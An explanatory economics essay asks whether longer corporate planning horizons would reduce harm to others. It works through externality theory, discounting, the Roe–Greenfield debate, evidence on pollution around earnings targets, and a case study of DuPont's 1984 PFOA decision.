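# Would companies that plan further ahead do less harm to society, or only lower their own costs?

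## When does a company count the harm it does to others?

Almost every business affects people who take no part in it. When a factory burns coal, its owner pays for the coal and its customers pay for the goods, but people downwind also pay to wash sooty clothes, repaint their walls and see the doctor more often. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not decide on it.

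A company that looks further ahead will change its plans to avoid harming others only if the harm will eventually become a cost to the company, or if it cares about the people it harms whether or not it ever has to pay them. A popular explanation of this sort of harm is that companies think only of the next quarter. If that is right, planning over decades should reduce the harm, and AI systems able to forecast and plan that far ahead should help, but only when the company has one of these two reasons to avoid it.

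### Smoke, taxes and bargains

The factory's private cost is what production costs its owner, such as coal, wages and machinery. Its social cost is what production costs everyone, including the owner. *Externalities*, Thomas Helbling's short introduction for the International Monetary Fund, lists some of the costs that make up the difference when a factory pollutes: a worse life for the homeowner near the smokestack, higher health care bills, and lost business in trades such as tourism. An owner who weighs only the private cost will produce too much. Suppose one more ton of output brings the owner $10 of profit and does $30 of damage downwind. The owner produces it, and people as a whole end up $20 worse off, leaving aside any gain to the buyer.

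Externalities can also be good. A company's research often helps other companies that never paid for it, so companies tend to do too little research.

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of the problem in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He wrote that industrialists are in general "interested, not in the social, but only in the private, net product" of what they do. His examples include factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made people do extra washing and light extra lamps. No contract between the factory and its customers will fix this, because the people harmed are not parties to it. Pigou proposed that the state tax harmful activities and subsidize helpful ones.

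The ideal tax equals the harm. If the factory is charged $30 for each ton, the owner stops making the ton that earned $10, keeps making any ton that earns more than $30, and fits a filter if it costs less than the tax it saves. Economists say that the tax internalizes the harm, meaning that the company bears it as a cost of its own and so weighs it when deciding. The owner doesn't have to become kinder for this to work, but the government needs a decent estimate of the damage and has to collect the money. Pigou thought that the real taxes of his day internalized harm only patchily. One of his examples was the British duty on petrol, which made motorists pay something towards the roads they wore out.

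Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists were too quick to recommend taxes on companies that harm others. He argued that stopping a factory's smoke helps its neighbors but hurts the factory, so economists should ask which harm is more serious. He also showed that the people concerned can sometimes settle the matter themselves.

In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's field. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6. The crop sells at $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth the extra $3. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so bargaining leads to the same herd size under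 both rules, and the law determines only who pays whom.

That result depends on the assumption that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. One rancher and one farmer can manage this, but smoke over a town affects thousands of people. Coase accepted that government regulation might well do better in such cases, although he thought economists generally overrated it and that doing nothing was often cheapest.

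Bargaining is even harder when the harm comes much later. Someone who will fall ill in twenty years because of what is in her water today does not know she has anything to bargain about. Some of the people a warmer climate will harm are not yet born. Helbling uses the atmosphere as his example of where private bargaining is not feasible, because everyone in the world benefits from the atmosphere and nobody has property rights in it.

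### How a harm comes back to the company

Few companies pay a tax equal to the harm they do, and few of their victims can bargain with them. The harm can still cost a company money, usually through reputation, regulation or liability. Reputation matters because customers, workers or investors who learn what a company has done can stop dealing with it or demand better terms. Under regulation, a government sets rules in advance, such as a ban on a chemical or a requirement to install a filter, and fines companies that break them. Under liability, courts make a company pay for harm after it has happened.

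*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), a study of the chemical company DuPont, points out that regulation, lawsuits and bad publicity each have well-known flaws, but that people tend to trust the combination. A private lawsuit can still succeed when regulators may be too close to an industry, and bad publicity is immediate even though the lawsuit may take years. Economists are fairly optimistic that the combination works. In a 2022 survey that the article cites, 47% of leading financial economists denied that profit maximization creates significant negative externalities, and only 30% said that it does.

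Whether the threat of legal and reputational losses deters a company from harming others depends partly on the size of those losses and the chance of detection. The basic rule comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker treated crime as one of many activities that harm others, and assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as anyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Shapira and Zingales apply the idea to a company that pollutes. In their account, it keeps polluting as long as the benefit exceeds the probability of detection multiplied by the sum of its legal and reputational losses.

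With time added, the rule for preventing a harm needs six quantities. Let C be the cost of prevention and H the harm. Let F be the penalty, which here covers everything the company would lose if someone held it to account, lost business included. Let p be the probability of that happening, T the number of years until it does, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the company marks down future sums. A profit-maximizing company prevents the harm when

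C < p × F / (1 + r)^T

and society as a whole does better with prevention when

C < H / (1 + r)^T

(The second line assumes that the harm and the penalty arrive together. Often the harm comes years earlier, and then marking it down over the same T years understates it.)

The product p × F is the expected penalty. The company's line does not include H, so the size of the harm matters to the company only to the extent that a bigger harm makes the penalty larger or more likely. Shapira and Zingales similarly say that managers who maximize shareholder value consider the sanction they expect to pay and ignore the social cost. Shapira and Zingales also stress that p and F are beliefs, so an executive acts on the odds as they appear at the time, even if that estimate is wrong.

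The rule simplifies by treating a 30% chance of losing 40 as being as bad as a certain loss of 12. Shapira and Zingales defend this by arguing that shareholders with money in many companies care mostly about averages. The assumption is less natural for an executive who might lose a job over the scandal.

### What delay does to a penalty

Discounting reverses compound interest to find what a future payment is worth today. At a rate of 10%, a payment of 100 due in a year is worth about 91 today, because 91 invested at 10% grows to 100. A payment of 100 due in twenty years is worth about 15 today at 10%, and about 67 at 2%. A company's time horizon here means the weight it gives to later costs and profits, so a longer horizon means a lower discount rate.

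A long delay greatly reduces the present value of a penalty. DuPont's sanctions for emitting one toxic chemical came to more than $1 billion, most of it between 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales calculate that these sanctions were worth only about $100 million in 1984, when DuPont's executives decided to keep emitting the chemical.

A rate of 10% is not unusual for a company. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the minimum returns that managers named on calls with investors between 2002 and 2021, and found an average of 15.7%. Part of that makes up for overhead costs that many companies leave out of their project forecasts. Among companies that include all their costs, the average was 11.5%. Managers put their actual cost of raising money at about 8.4%. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a shorter account of this research, adds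 that roughly 90% of large firms use such rates to decide on investments and that most change theirs less than once in five years. Companies use these rates to judge investments, and may well treat a future lawsuit differently. For DuPont's penalties, Shapira and Zingales used the interest rate on safe government debt, which was 9.8% in 1984.

2% is a reasonable choice for a patient rate. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Moritz Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked experts which rate governments should use for public projects, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. The article *Circular A-4* (2025) describes how new guidance for US federal agencies lowered the central rate from 3% to 2%, but the government withdrew that guidance in January 2025 (Joseph Cordes, 2026). Companies' rates include inflation and a reward for risk, and the 2% includes neither, so the contrast between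 10% and 2% overstates how much more patient the experts are than the companies, though it is adequate as an illustration.

### Horizon, forecast and objective

People who say that a company should "think long term" may want any of several changes. A longer horizon lowers r. Better forecasts make the company's beliefs about the harm, the penalty, the odds and the timing more accurate. A wider objective includes harm to other people, so that H starts to count for its own sake.

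Pigou used different terms, but his examples of tenant farmers and factory smoke already separated how far ahead an owner plans from whose costs the owner counts. A tenant nearing the end of a lease often takes so much out of the soil that yields stay low for years afterwards. A longer lease reduces this problem, as does a contract that pays the departing tenant for improvements, because the tenant overuses the soil when someone else will own the later crops. But a factory owner who plans to stay for a century has no more reason to filter smoke than one who will sell next year, unless the smoke costs the owner money in the meantime.

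An example with round numbers shows how much each change can do. A company can prevent a harm of 100 by spending 6 now. If it does nothing, the harm happens in twenty years, and with some probability the company then pays a penalty of 40. Here is what the harm and the penalty are worth today, to be compared with the 6:

| | At 10% | At 2% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm to society | 14.9 | 67.3 | 100 |
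| Penalty, certain to come | 5.9 | 26.9 | 40 |
| Penalty, 30% chance | 1.8 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Penalty, 10% chance | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4 |

Prevention is worthwhile for society at every one of these discount rates, but not always for the company. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the impatient company weighs a prevention cost of 6 against an expected penalty of 1.8 and lets the harm happen. The patient company weighs the same 6 against 8.1 and prevents it. The decision switches at a discount rate of about 3.5%. So the popular view is correct in some cases, where the same company, under the same law, does less harm because it looks further ahead.

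With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 4 before discounting, and discounting cannot raise it. Even a company that gave 2046 the same weight as today would still choose to save 6, because that is more than the penalty it expects.

The right-hand column shows that as the discount rate falls, the company's figure rises only towards the penalty it expects, 12 or 4, and not towards the full harm of 100. If prevention cost 20 instead of 6, society would still want it at a rate of 2%, but a company with a 30% chance of getting caught would not pay for it however low its discount rate. Its expected penalty is 12% of the harm, and because the penalty and the harm arrive in the same year, that share is the same at any discount rate. The share rises only if the penalty becomes larger or more likely.

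The same numbers give a break-even probability, the chance of getting caught above which preventing the harm is cheaper than risking the penalty. At 2% it is about 22%, and for a perfectly patient company it is 15%. At 10% there isn't one: even a penalty certain to come is worth 5.9, just short of the cost of prevention. (Shapira and Zingales put the figure for DuPont's decision in 1984 at 19%.)

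Better forecasts can lead a company to prevent more harm or less. Suppose the patient company believes it has a 30% chance of getting caught, and so spends the 6 to prevent the harm. It then studies the matter, finds that inspectors are few and lawsuits of this kind usually fail, and concludes that the true chance is 10%. Its expected penalty drops from 8.1 to 2.7, which is less than the 6, so it stops preventing the harm, even though its patience and values haven't changed. A company that starts out too confident of escaping punishment might instead raise its estimate from 10% to 30% and begin to spend. We would need evidence from real companies to know which case is more common.

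Knowing more about the harm does not by itself give a company more reason to prevent it. If the company learns that the harm will be 300 and not 100, prevention is worth three times as much to society as the company had thought. The company's own gain from prevention changes only if it expects regulators, courts or customers to respond to the larger figure.

A company may count some fraction of the harm to others on top of its own expected penalty, either because its managers choose to or because its shareholders want it to. If the company has only a 10% chance of getting caught, patience doesn't lead it to prevent the harm when it counts only its own costs, but patience does reduce the share of other people's losses it would need to count. At a discount rate of 2%, it will prevent the harm if it counts just 5 cents of every dollar that other people lose, compared with about 36 cents at a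 rate of 10%.

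## Are short horizons the cause of corporate harm?

People who blame corporate harm on short horizons usually believe that a company has to treat others well to prosper for long. They argue that paying fair wages and keeping rivers clean costs money this quarter, but that the company earns it back over the years through loyal staff, a good reputation and fewer lawsuits. Economists call this the win-win view. If it is right, a company that pollutes is misjudging its own interests and would stop if it planned further ahead.

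In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), Michael Jensen gave a careful version of this view, which he called enlightened value maximization. He argued that managers should look after everyone with a stake in the company, such as employees, customers and lenders, but when those people's interests conflict, managers should choose whatever adds most to the company's long-run value. He wanted a single yardstick because managers with two dozen goals have no principled way to trade one against another. He expected this to leave society as well off as it can be, "apart from the possibility of externalities and monopoly power" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Resolving the Conflict*). That exception is large, because it covers smoke, leaking chemicals and many of the other harms people have in mind when they call companies short-sighted.

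People tend to leave this exception out of public debate. Theresa May, as British prime minister, contrasted "transient shareholders" with the workers and communities who have a stake in a business. David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts found lawyers, investors and journalists who treat a company's environmental and social record as fundamentally a matter of time horizon, and listed this belief among seven myths. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, cites both examples in *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022) and argues that people who talk this way confuse two different problems.

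### Harming its own future and harming other people

A company can damage its own future. It may invest too little, cut research that would have paid off, or buy back its own shares with cash it could have put to better use. Roe calls this Type A, and agrees that a longer horizon would help wherever the problem is serious. (In a book on the subject Roe concludes that it seldom is.)

A company can also harm other people by polluting, mistreating employees or taking risks that could bring down the banking system. Roe calls this Type B, and objects to calling it short-termism because the company may benefit in the long run as well as the short. A company that leaks toxins into the groundwater for decades has a long-term strategy that badly harms its neighbors.

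Roe compares the company to someone driving to work, whose exhaust adds to damage that will arrive decades from now. Although that delay may make the driver look short-sighted, planning carefully for her own old age would give her almost no more reason to leave the car at home, because nearly all the damage falls on other people.

Scandals can make corporate harm look like the result of short-term thinking even when a company with a long horizon would have done the same. Roe imagines 1,000 companies that each gain $1 million by doing something harmful. Regulators or the press catch one of them, and it loses $50 million. People who read about that company will conclude that it sacrificed its future for a quick profit. But each company had only a 0.1% chance of being caught, so its expected loss was $50,000, far less than the $1 million gain. Leaving aside the delay before the penalty, the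 chance of being caught would have to be twenty times higher, at 2%, for the expected loss to equal the gain. The other 999 companies never make the news, and a longer horizon would give them no reason to behave differently.

Roe also argues that companies give so little weight to lawsuits ten or twenty years away because those lawsuits are less likely to succeed, or to happen at all. By then the company may have closed or merged. Causes become harder to prove, so lawyers can argue over whether asbestos or cigarettes made a worker ill. Statutes of limitations, the legal deadlines for bringing a case, eventually bar even a strong claim. In the decision rule from the previous section, all of these lower p, the probability of having to pay, and they would matter even to a company with a discount rate of zero. So a company's neglect of distant harm is weak evidence for the usual diagnosis, that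 it discounts the future too steeply.

Roe accepts that short horizons sometimes matter. An executive who expects to leave before anyone discovers the company's pollution can collect a bonus on this year's profit and leave a successor to deal with the damage. Roe's remedy is to pay executives in stock that they must hold for many years, so that they still own it when the company has to pay for the damage. This doesn't work if the company never has to pay, because the pollution then won't lower the stock price and the executive loses nothing by holding the stock. DuPont, the subject of the next section, polluted for about six decades, and Roe thinks its long-term shareholders profited from the pollution.

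Roe interprets the 2008 financial crisis in much the same way. The official American inquiry partly blamed pay that rewarded bankers for short-term results. Roe imagines bankers who receive company stock over the long run. Their bank usually earns them a million dollars a year but occasionally costs the economy a trillion. They would still take the risk, because taxpayers and workers would bear most of the loss.

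The evidence on bankers' pay is less clear than the thought experiment. Roe cites studies for and against the claim that banks with shorter-term pay were more vulnerable. He puts more weight on the finding that banks did better when their executives held debt-like claims such as fixed pensions, which lose value if the bank does badly but don't rise if it does well. He concludes from this that payoffs matter more than horizons. But a pension also pays out late in life, so it changes both an executive's horizon and what she stands to lose, and the finding can't clearly separate the two effects.

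Index funds are a better test of the idea. They buy a slice of the whole stock market and sell a company's shares only when it drops out of the index, which makes them about as patient as an owner can be. Some scholars hope they will restrain polluters, but Roe notes that this hope rests on the funds' broad holdings and has little to do with their patience. A fund that owns both a polluter and the companies the pollution hurts bears some of the loss, but not much of it. Index funds own about 20% of the stock market, about half the economy is in private companies, and much of the harm from dirty air is to people's lungs rather than to any company's profits. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance*, which defends a position close to Jensen's, also states that "only a small portion" of externalities shows up in shareholders' portfolios.

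### Is discounting itself a way of shifting costs?

Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, argues in *The Puzzle of Short-Termism* (2011) that managers find it especially attractive to push costs into the future. People who will bear a cost in twenty years are less aware of it than people who bear one today, and those who do find out have more trouble getting a regulator's attention. Greenfield calls this a future externality, and he counts the company's own future shareholders among its victims.

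Greenfield argues that investors often can't tell when managers are wrecking a company's future. If they could, they would offer less for its shares, and the falling price should stop the managers. But profit from ignoring a risk looks the same in the accounts as profit from a good plan that has matured, and finding out which it is costs money. Meanwhile, a private equity fund that controls the company, or an executive with a lot of stock, can sell before everyone else finds out.

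This is a plausible account of how a company comes to damage its own future. It explains less about harm to outsiders, because Greenfield assumes for the sake of the essay that a company's interests and society's coincide in the long run. He mentions that he has disagreed with this elsewhere, and Roe disputes it too.

Greenfield's later work with Frank Partnoy, a law professor at Berkeley, doesn't rely on that assumption. In *The Externality of Discounted Externalities* (2025), they argue that even a company that knows it will eventually pay for all the harm it does will spend too little on prevention, because it discounts future costs at a higher rate than society does.

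Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Suppose that ten years earlier Boeing had foreseen the crashes and expected to pay the full cost, at $10 million per life. At a discount rate of 7%, which Greenfield and Partnoy consider low for a company, avoiding the crashes would have been worth about $1.7 billion to Boeing. At a social rate of 1% it would have been worth about $3.1 billion. Any precaution costing between those two figures would have been worth taking for society but not for the company. Greenfield and Partnoy call the difference an externality in its own right, and suggest that courts add a "kicker" to damages to make up for it. For one $10 million life lost ten years from now, the award would have to be about $17.8 million. (They round along the way and say $17 million.)

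Roe accepts that companies discount more steeply than governments should. He doesn't think companies should switch to the lower rate, because they would then misjudge their ordinary investments. He would rather the government tax or regulate the harm directly. Greenfield and Partnoy mostly want similar policies, including larger damages, subsidies and safety rules, although they would also encourage company boards to use a low rate when lives are at stake. The three disagree less about policy than about whether to call the problem one of time horizons.

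In the previous section's example, a harm of 100 arrives in twenty years. If the company expects to pay for all of it, as Greenfield and Partnoy assume, lowering its discount rate from 10% to 2% raises the amount it counts from 14.9 to 67.3, which is as much as society counts at 2%. If it expects to pay for only 12%, the lower rate still leaves 88% of the harm out of the calculation. The value of a longer horizon therefore depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for, and Roe's argument is strongest where that share is small. A longer horizon also makes less difference when the harm arrives sooner. For a harm two years away, a company that pays in full and discounts at 10% already counts about 86% of what society does.

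Greenfield and Partnoy suggest that if discount rates matter in practice, we might expect risky products to come from companies with high rates. They point to electric scooters, where start-ups such as Bird and Spin dominated the early market. A mature company with a rate of 7% would treat a $10 million court judgment five years away as a cost of a little over $7 million today, while a start-up with a rate of 30% would treat it as $2.7 million. Discounting may be part of the explanation, but they also mention that a start-up is quite likely to fail before an injured rider gets to court, so it would have reason to ignore the judgment even if it were perfectly patient.

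Investors' discount rates can also block projects that would reduce harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Limits of Aligning Corporate Law With Environmental and Sustainability Regulation* (2025) describes how green investments often fail private investors' tests because the benefits come late and investors use much higher rates than governments do. A lower rate makes a solar plant look better to an owner who can sell the electricity, but it doesn't give the owner any of the benefit that a cooler climate brings to other people.

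### The dispute in Europe

This disagreement has affected European policy. In 2020 the European Commission published a study by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on directors' duties and sustainable corporate governance. Roe describes the European initiatives of this period as attempts to protect the climate by reducing shareholders' influence over executives. The reasoning is that impatient shareholders make executives delay investments in cutting emissions, so executives with more freedom would invest sooner.

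Roe, Holger Spamann, Jesse Fried and Charles Wang published a critique of the Commission's work in 2021. Roe objects that an executive with more freedom from shareholders still runs a company that doesn't pay for its emissions. He also argues that these reforms are appealing because they cost the government nothing and let politicians feel they have done something about the climate without raising the gasoline tax.

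Gosling (2022) agrees in *Missing the Target*, a review of Roe's book, and would put the effort into stronger regulation, including more staff for regulators. Roe and Gosling could both be right that Europe chose the wrong remedy even if short-term pressure does some harm. To find out how much harm it does, we need data on what companies do under that pressure.

### What companies do to hit a number

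Financial analysts publish forecasts of how much a company will earn per share, and the share price can drop sharply if the company falls short. A company that meets the forecast exactly, or beats it by a cent or two, may well have cut back on something to get there. Researchers can therefore study short-term pressure by comparing what a company does in years when it just meets the forecast with what it does in other years.

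American companies release about 15% more toxic chemicals in years when their earnings per share meet the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents. The estimate covers 559 companies with about 4,500 plants, which reported their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2018. It compares each company with itself over time and allows for changes that affected its whole industry.

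A few details suggest that managers were saving money on pollution control. Releases didn't rise at companies that beat the forecast comfortably, so the extra pollution isn't simply a by-product of a good year. At the companies that polluted more, production didn't rise unusually, but the cost of goods fell relative to sales. Some equipment makes this kind of saving easy. For example, staff can switch off a scrubber, a device that washes toxic gas out of exhaust, and switch it back on later.

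Zheng Liu, Hongtao Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in China, where they linked individual plants' emissions records from 2003 to 2012 with the plants' financial accounts. According to *Profit vs Planet*, a summary from Smith School of Business, at the university where some of them work, plants whose companies were under pressure to meet earnings targets emitted 0.257 kilograms more sulfur dioxide per 1,000 yuan of output, or 26.7% more.

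In both countries, close monitoring seems to remove most of the effect. American companies under pressure did not release more lead, ozone or sulfur dioxide, which the authorities track in real time. In China, the effect was smaller in zones with special sulfur dioxide controls and around the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The Chinese effect was concentrated in companies owned by the central government, which local environmental officials have trouble disciplining, and private companies showed no increase.

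The decision rule offers an explanation. When a monitor detects a violation within hours, the penalty follows quickly, so an impatient company gives it nearly as much weight as a patient one. When nobody will ever notice the violation, both kinds of company ignore it. Short-term pressure changes the decision in the cases between these two, where the company could face a loss but probably not this year, and where cutting back on prevention saves money quickly.

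Pressure to meet the forecast adds roughly 2%, or a little less, to the American companies' total pollution. They just met or barely beat the forecast in about 12% of the years in the data, and they released about 15% more pollution in those years. This estimate assumes that those years were otherwise typical.

A longer horizon could have a larger effect than this 2%, because the method compares each company with itself and so misses anything that stays the same from year to year. A company that refuses to buy a filter because the savings are too far away will pollute heavily every year, and the comparison won't detect the effect. Nor will it detect the effect if the company refuses because it never expects to pay for the pollution. The 2% measures the effect of one kind of pressure in the years when it was strongest, and either explanation could account for most of the remaining 98%.

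One American result doesn't fit the win-win view well. Companies with good environmental ratings pollute less on average, but when they need to hit the forecast, they increase their pollution more than other companies do. Within a company, the increase is larger at plants with cleaner records. A plausible reason is that regulators and the public will forgive an occasional bad year if the company has a good record. If so, a company can build a good reputation over the long term and then rely on it when it pollutes more, as we might expect from a manager who treats good conduct as an investment.

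Workers can also be harmed when companies try to meet forecasts. Corporate Knights' *When companies massage the books, the environment takes a hit*, an article by two of the Chinese study's authors, describes research by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017). They found higher rates of injury and illness at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts, and traced the increase to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending. The article also describes a study that links earnings management to unpaid overtime and under-reported hours. A company needs its workers to keep turning up, unlike the people who live downwind of its factory, but that wasn't enough to protect them in years when managers were trying to meet a forecast.

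### Would less pressure from investors help?

Jing, Keasey and colleagues found in *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* that companies released more toxic chemicals after losing analysts. This is evidence against the idea that companies would pollute less if analysts left them alone. The companies studied had lost analysts because brokerage firms closed or merged, for reasons unrelated to the companies' pollution. The rise was larger at companies that had few analysts to begin with and at companies that environmental regulators watched less closely.

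The likely reason is that analysts do more than set targets. Jing and colleagues describe them as outside monitors who help to expose fraud and other misconduct. When there were fewer analysts, people asked fewer environmental questions on the companies' calls with investors, big shareholders found it more expensive to monitor the companies, and the companies invested less in pollution control. This is compatible with the evidence on earnings forecasts. A manager can be tempted to switch off a scrubber in December to meet an analyst's forecast, even if the same analyst's questions make it riskier to have no scrubber at all. But it counts against shielding executives from the stock market as a way to reduce pollution, since that would weaken analysts' scrutiny as well as the pressure to meet their forecasts.

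Evidence on activist investors supports the same conclusion. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2020), whom Roe cites, found that emissions fall at companies targeted by activist hedge funds. These funds buy into a company and demand changes, and critics of short-termism usually blame them. Roe attributes the fall in emissions partly to better management and partly to the companies doing less. Where companies did less, some of the pollution may have moved to competitors.

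That worry is smaller when investors campaign about the environment itself. In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2019) used data on individual plants and found that companies targeted by environmental activists cut their toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions and cancer-causing pollution. Air quality improved within a mile of the plants. The companies made these cuts by spending more on new pollution controls. The researchers rule out a fall in production as the explanation, and present evidence that the companies were responding to the activists' specific demands. These investors may also have been unusually patient, but they asked for less pollution, and the companies had to answer to them whether or not the spending would pay for itself.

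## What did DuPont's own numbers say about polluting?

Researchers can tell from plant data when companies pollute more, but they need internal documents to learn what managers expected to pay for it. Lawsuits forced DuPont to hand over thousands of such documents about one chemical, and Shapira and Zingales used them to reconstruct what polluting cost and saved the company.

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, known inside the company as C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia beside the Ohio River. Between 1951 and 2003, the plant released about 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the river, landfills and the air. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. About 70,000 people had been drinking water contaminated with it. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular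 cancer and thyroid disease.

DuPont is a useful test of the popular view because it was already known for thinking long term, which is partly why Shapira and Zingales chose it. According to the usual theories, a company so old and so careful of its reputation is among the least likely to pollute as it did.

### What the managers knew in 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1979 the company's laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. Two years later 3M, which supplied the chemical, told DuPont about birth defects in rats. DuPont moved its female workers away from PFOA and monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers. Two of the babies were born with defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont did not alert the authorities or the people living nearby.

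In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from around the area, and the company learned that PFOA had reached the public supply. Managers met at headquarters on May 22. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to cut the emissions (abatement), or keep using it without abatement. DuPont chose the third option. The environmental advocacy group EWG (2003) put the plant's PFOA releases at 37,000 pounds in 1984 and 86,806 pounds in 1999.

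The meeting record suggests the managers were less certain of the danger than this history might imply. Schmid (1984), in *C-8 Meeting Summary*, reported a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low, long-term exposure. An attached chart listed it as causing neither cancer nor birth defects. Shapira and Zingales point out that the memo omitted important findings, but accept that the documents give no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt anyone.

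The managers agreed that "corporate image, and corporate liability" would decide the matter. They thought the costs of acting were small for DuPont as a whole but would threaten the part of the business that had to pay them. Schmid expected the legal and medical staff to call for total elimination, and guessed that DuPont would eventually achieve it without penalizing the business. He recorded no final decision, so we have to infer the choice from what DuPont did next.

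### What abatement would have cost

According to the memo, an incinerator would cost about $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put its total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 value. Managers thought stopping altogether would put $100–200 million in profit at risk every year, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion.

They compared this with the harm to the health of the 70,000 people, which they estimated at $369 million or more. They estimated how many extra cases of each disease the exposure caused per year from 1984 to 2013, then added up the medical bills and the value of the lives lost, at $3.6 million per life. They didn't count damage to the environment or harm to people living elsewhere.

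Shapira and Zingales call this ultraconservative, but some of their inputs look high. They assume 140 extra cases of thyroid disease a year, or about 4,060 over 29 years, but report that only 3,500 people had been diagnosed with any of the six diseases by 2012. (That is also the number who sued, so it may leave out people who were ill but didn't sue.) Still, the conclusion can hold despite a large error, because a tenth of $369 million is about twice the cost of the incinerator.

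Both figures use the same discount rate, 5.6% after inflation, which is well above the 2% that most experts accept for public projects. So the gap between $18.8 million and $369 million doesn't depend on patience. Anyone who counted the neighbors' health would have bought the incinerator even at the company's 5.6% rate.

DuPont's own bill came much later. Its known legal sanctions up to 2017 were:

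| Year | Sanction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water | $107 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | about $350 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $16.5 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million |

Discounted at 9.8%, the whole list was worth about $97 million in 1984, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million. About two-thirds of that comes from the payments in 2005, although the payment in 2017 was the biggest. (A single payment of $1 billion in 2017, the shorthand they use in their introduction, would have been worth only about $46 million.)

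The break-even probability of getting caught was 19% ($18.8 million divided by $100 million). Below that, the incinerator would have lost money for shareholders. Stopping production would have lost money even if DuPont had been certain of getting caught, because the profits at stake were about eleven times the sanctions.

### Would a more patient DuPont have bought the incinerator?

The $18.8 million appears to be the $1 million building cost plus the value of $1 million a year forever, discounted at 5.6%. But DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, so it would have needed the incinerator for about 29 years. Counting only those years lowers the cost to $15.2 million and the break-even probability to about 16%.

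The next table repeats the calculation at other discount rates. It uses Shapira and Zingales's inputs, but the results are not theirs. The running costs rise with prices, so their discount rate is the rate shown minus expected inflation of 4.2%.

| Discount rate | Incinerator, 29 years | Sanctions | Break-even, 29 years | Break-even if the costs never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | $10.9 million | $43 million | 25% | 27% |
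| 9.8% | $15.2 million | $97 million | 16% | 19% |
| 6% | $23.4 million | $237 million | 10% | 24% |
| 4.2% | $30 million | $372 million | 8% | none |

If DuPont were more patient and discounted at 6% instead of 9.8%, it would give more than twice as much weight to the sanctions and about 50% more to the cost of running the incinerator. Because the sanctions gain more weight, the break-even probability of having to pay them falls from 16% to 10%. A longer horizon would therefore have changed the decision, from polluting to buying the incinerator, only if the managers put that probability between 10% and 16%. Outside that range, DuPont would make the same choice at either discount rate, which is to pollute if the probability is lower and buy the incinerator if it is higher.

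If the running costs never ended, the same increase in patience would make the company less willing to prevent the harm, because the break-even probability would rise from 19% to 24%. A more patient company gives more weight to the distant lawsuit, but also to the cost of running an incinerator in 2050 and every year after that. I don't think this version fits DuPont, since it compares endless costs with sanctions that stop in 2017. But patience can discourage prevention when the costs of prevention last longer than the penalties. This couldn't happen in the earlier example, where the company paid only once, up front.

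The table includes a 13.5% row because Shapira and Zingales give that as the ten-year government rate on the day of the meeting. They discount the sanctions at the three-month government rate, which seems a strange choice for payments 21 and 33 years away. Using the ten-year rate would strengthen their conclusion that polluting paid.

### How likely was DuPont to get caught?

Nobody at the meeting seems to have written down the probability that DuPont would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have looked small, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely things happened.

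The first involved the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Through a family connection they found Robert Bilott, a lawyer at a large firm who normally defended chemical companies. He knew the industry well enough to notice a passing mention of an obscure chemical in tens of thousands of documents.

Second, Bilott obtained candid emails from one of DuPont's lawyers, who had run workshops for employees on how to avoid leaving a paper trail. Email was new enough that he and his colleagues didn't realize the company's servers were keeping everything.

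Then West Virginia's highest court ruled in an unrelated case that people exposed to a dangerous substance could claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. Most states still don't allow this. A case against 3M over the same pollution stalled in Minnesota, where the courts had not recognized such claims.

Bilott's team won a $70 million cash payment in the class action and spent it on research instead of sending everyone a small check. They offered residents $400 each to take a blood test and answer questions. About 65,000 people took part, and the scientific panel used the results to establish the links to disease that led to the $670 million settlement.

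If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four happening would have been 6.25%. Shapira and Zingales offer this figure only as an illustration, but it is lower than every break-even probability in the table. The lowest, in the bottom row, is 8%, which assumes that DuPont discounted only for inflation.

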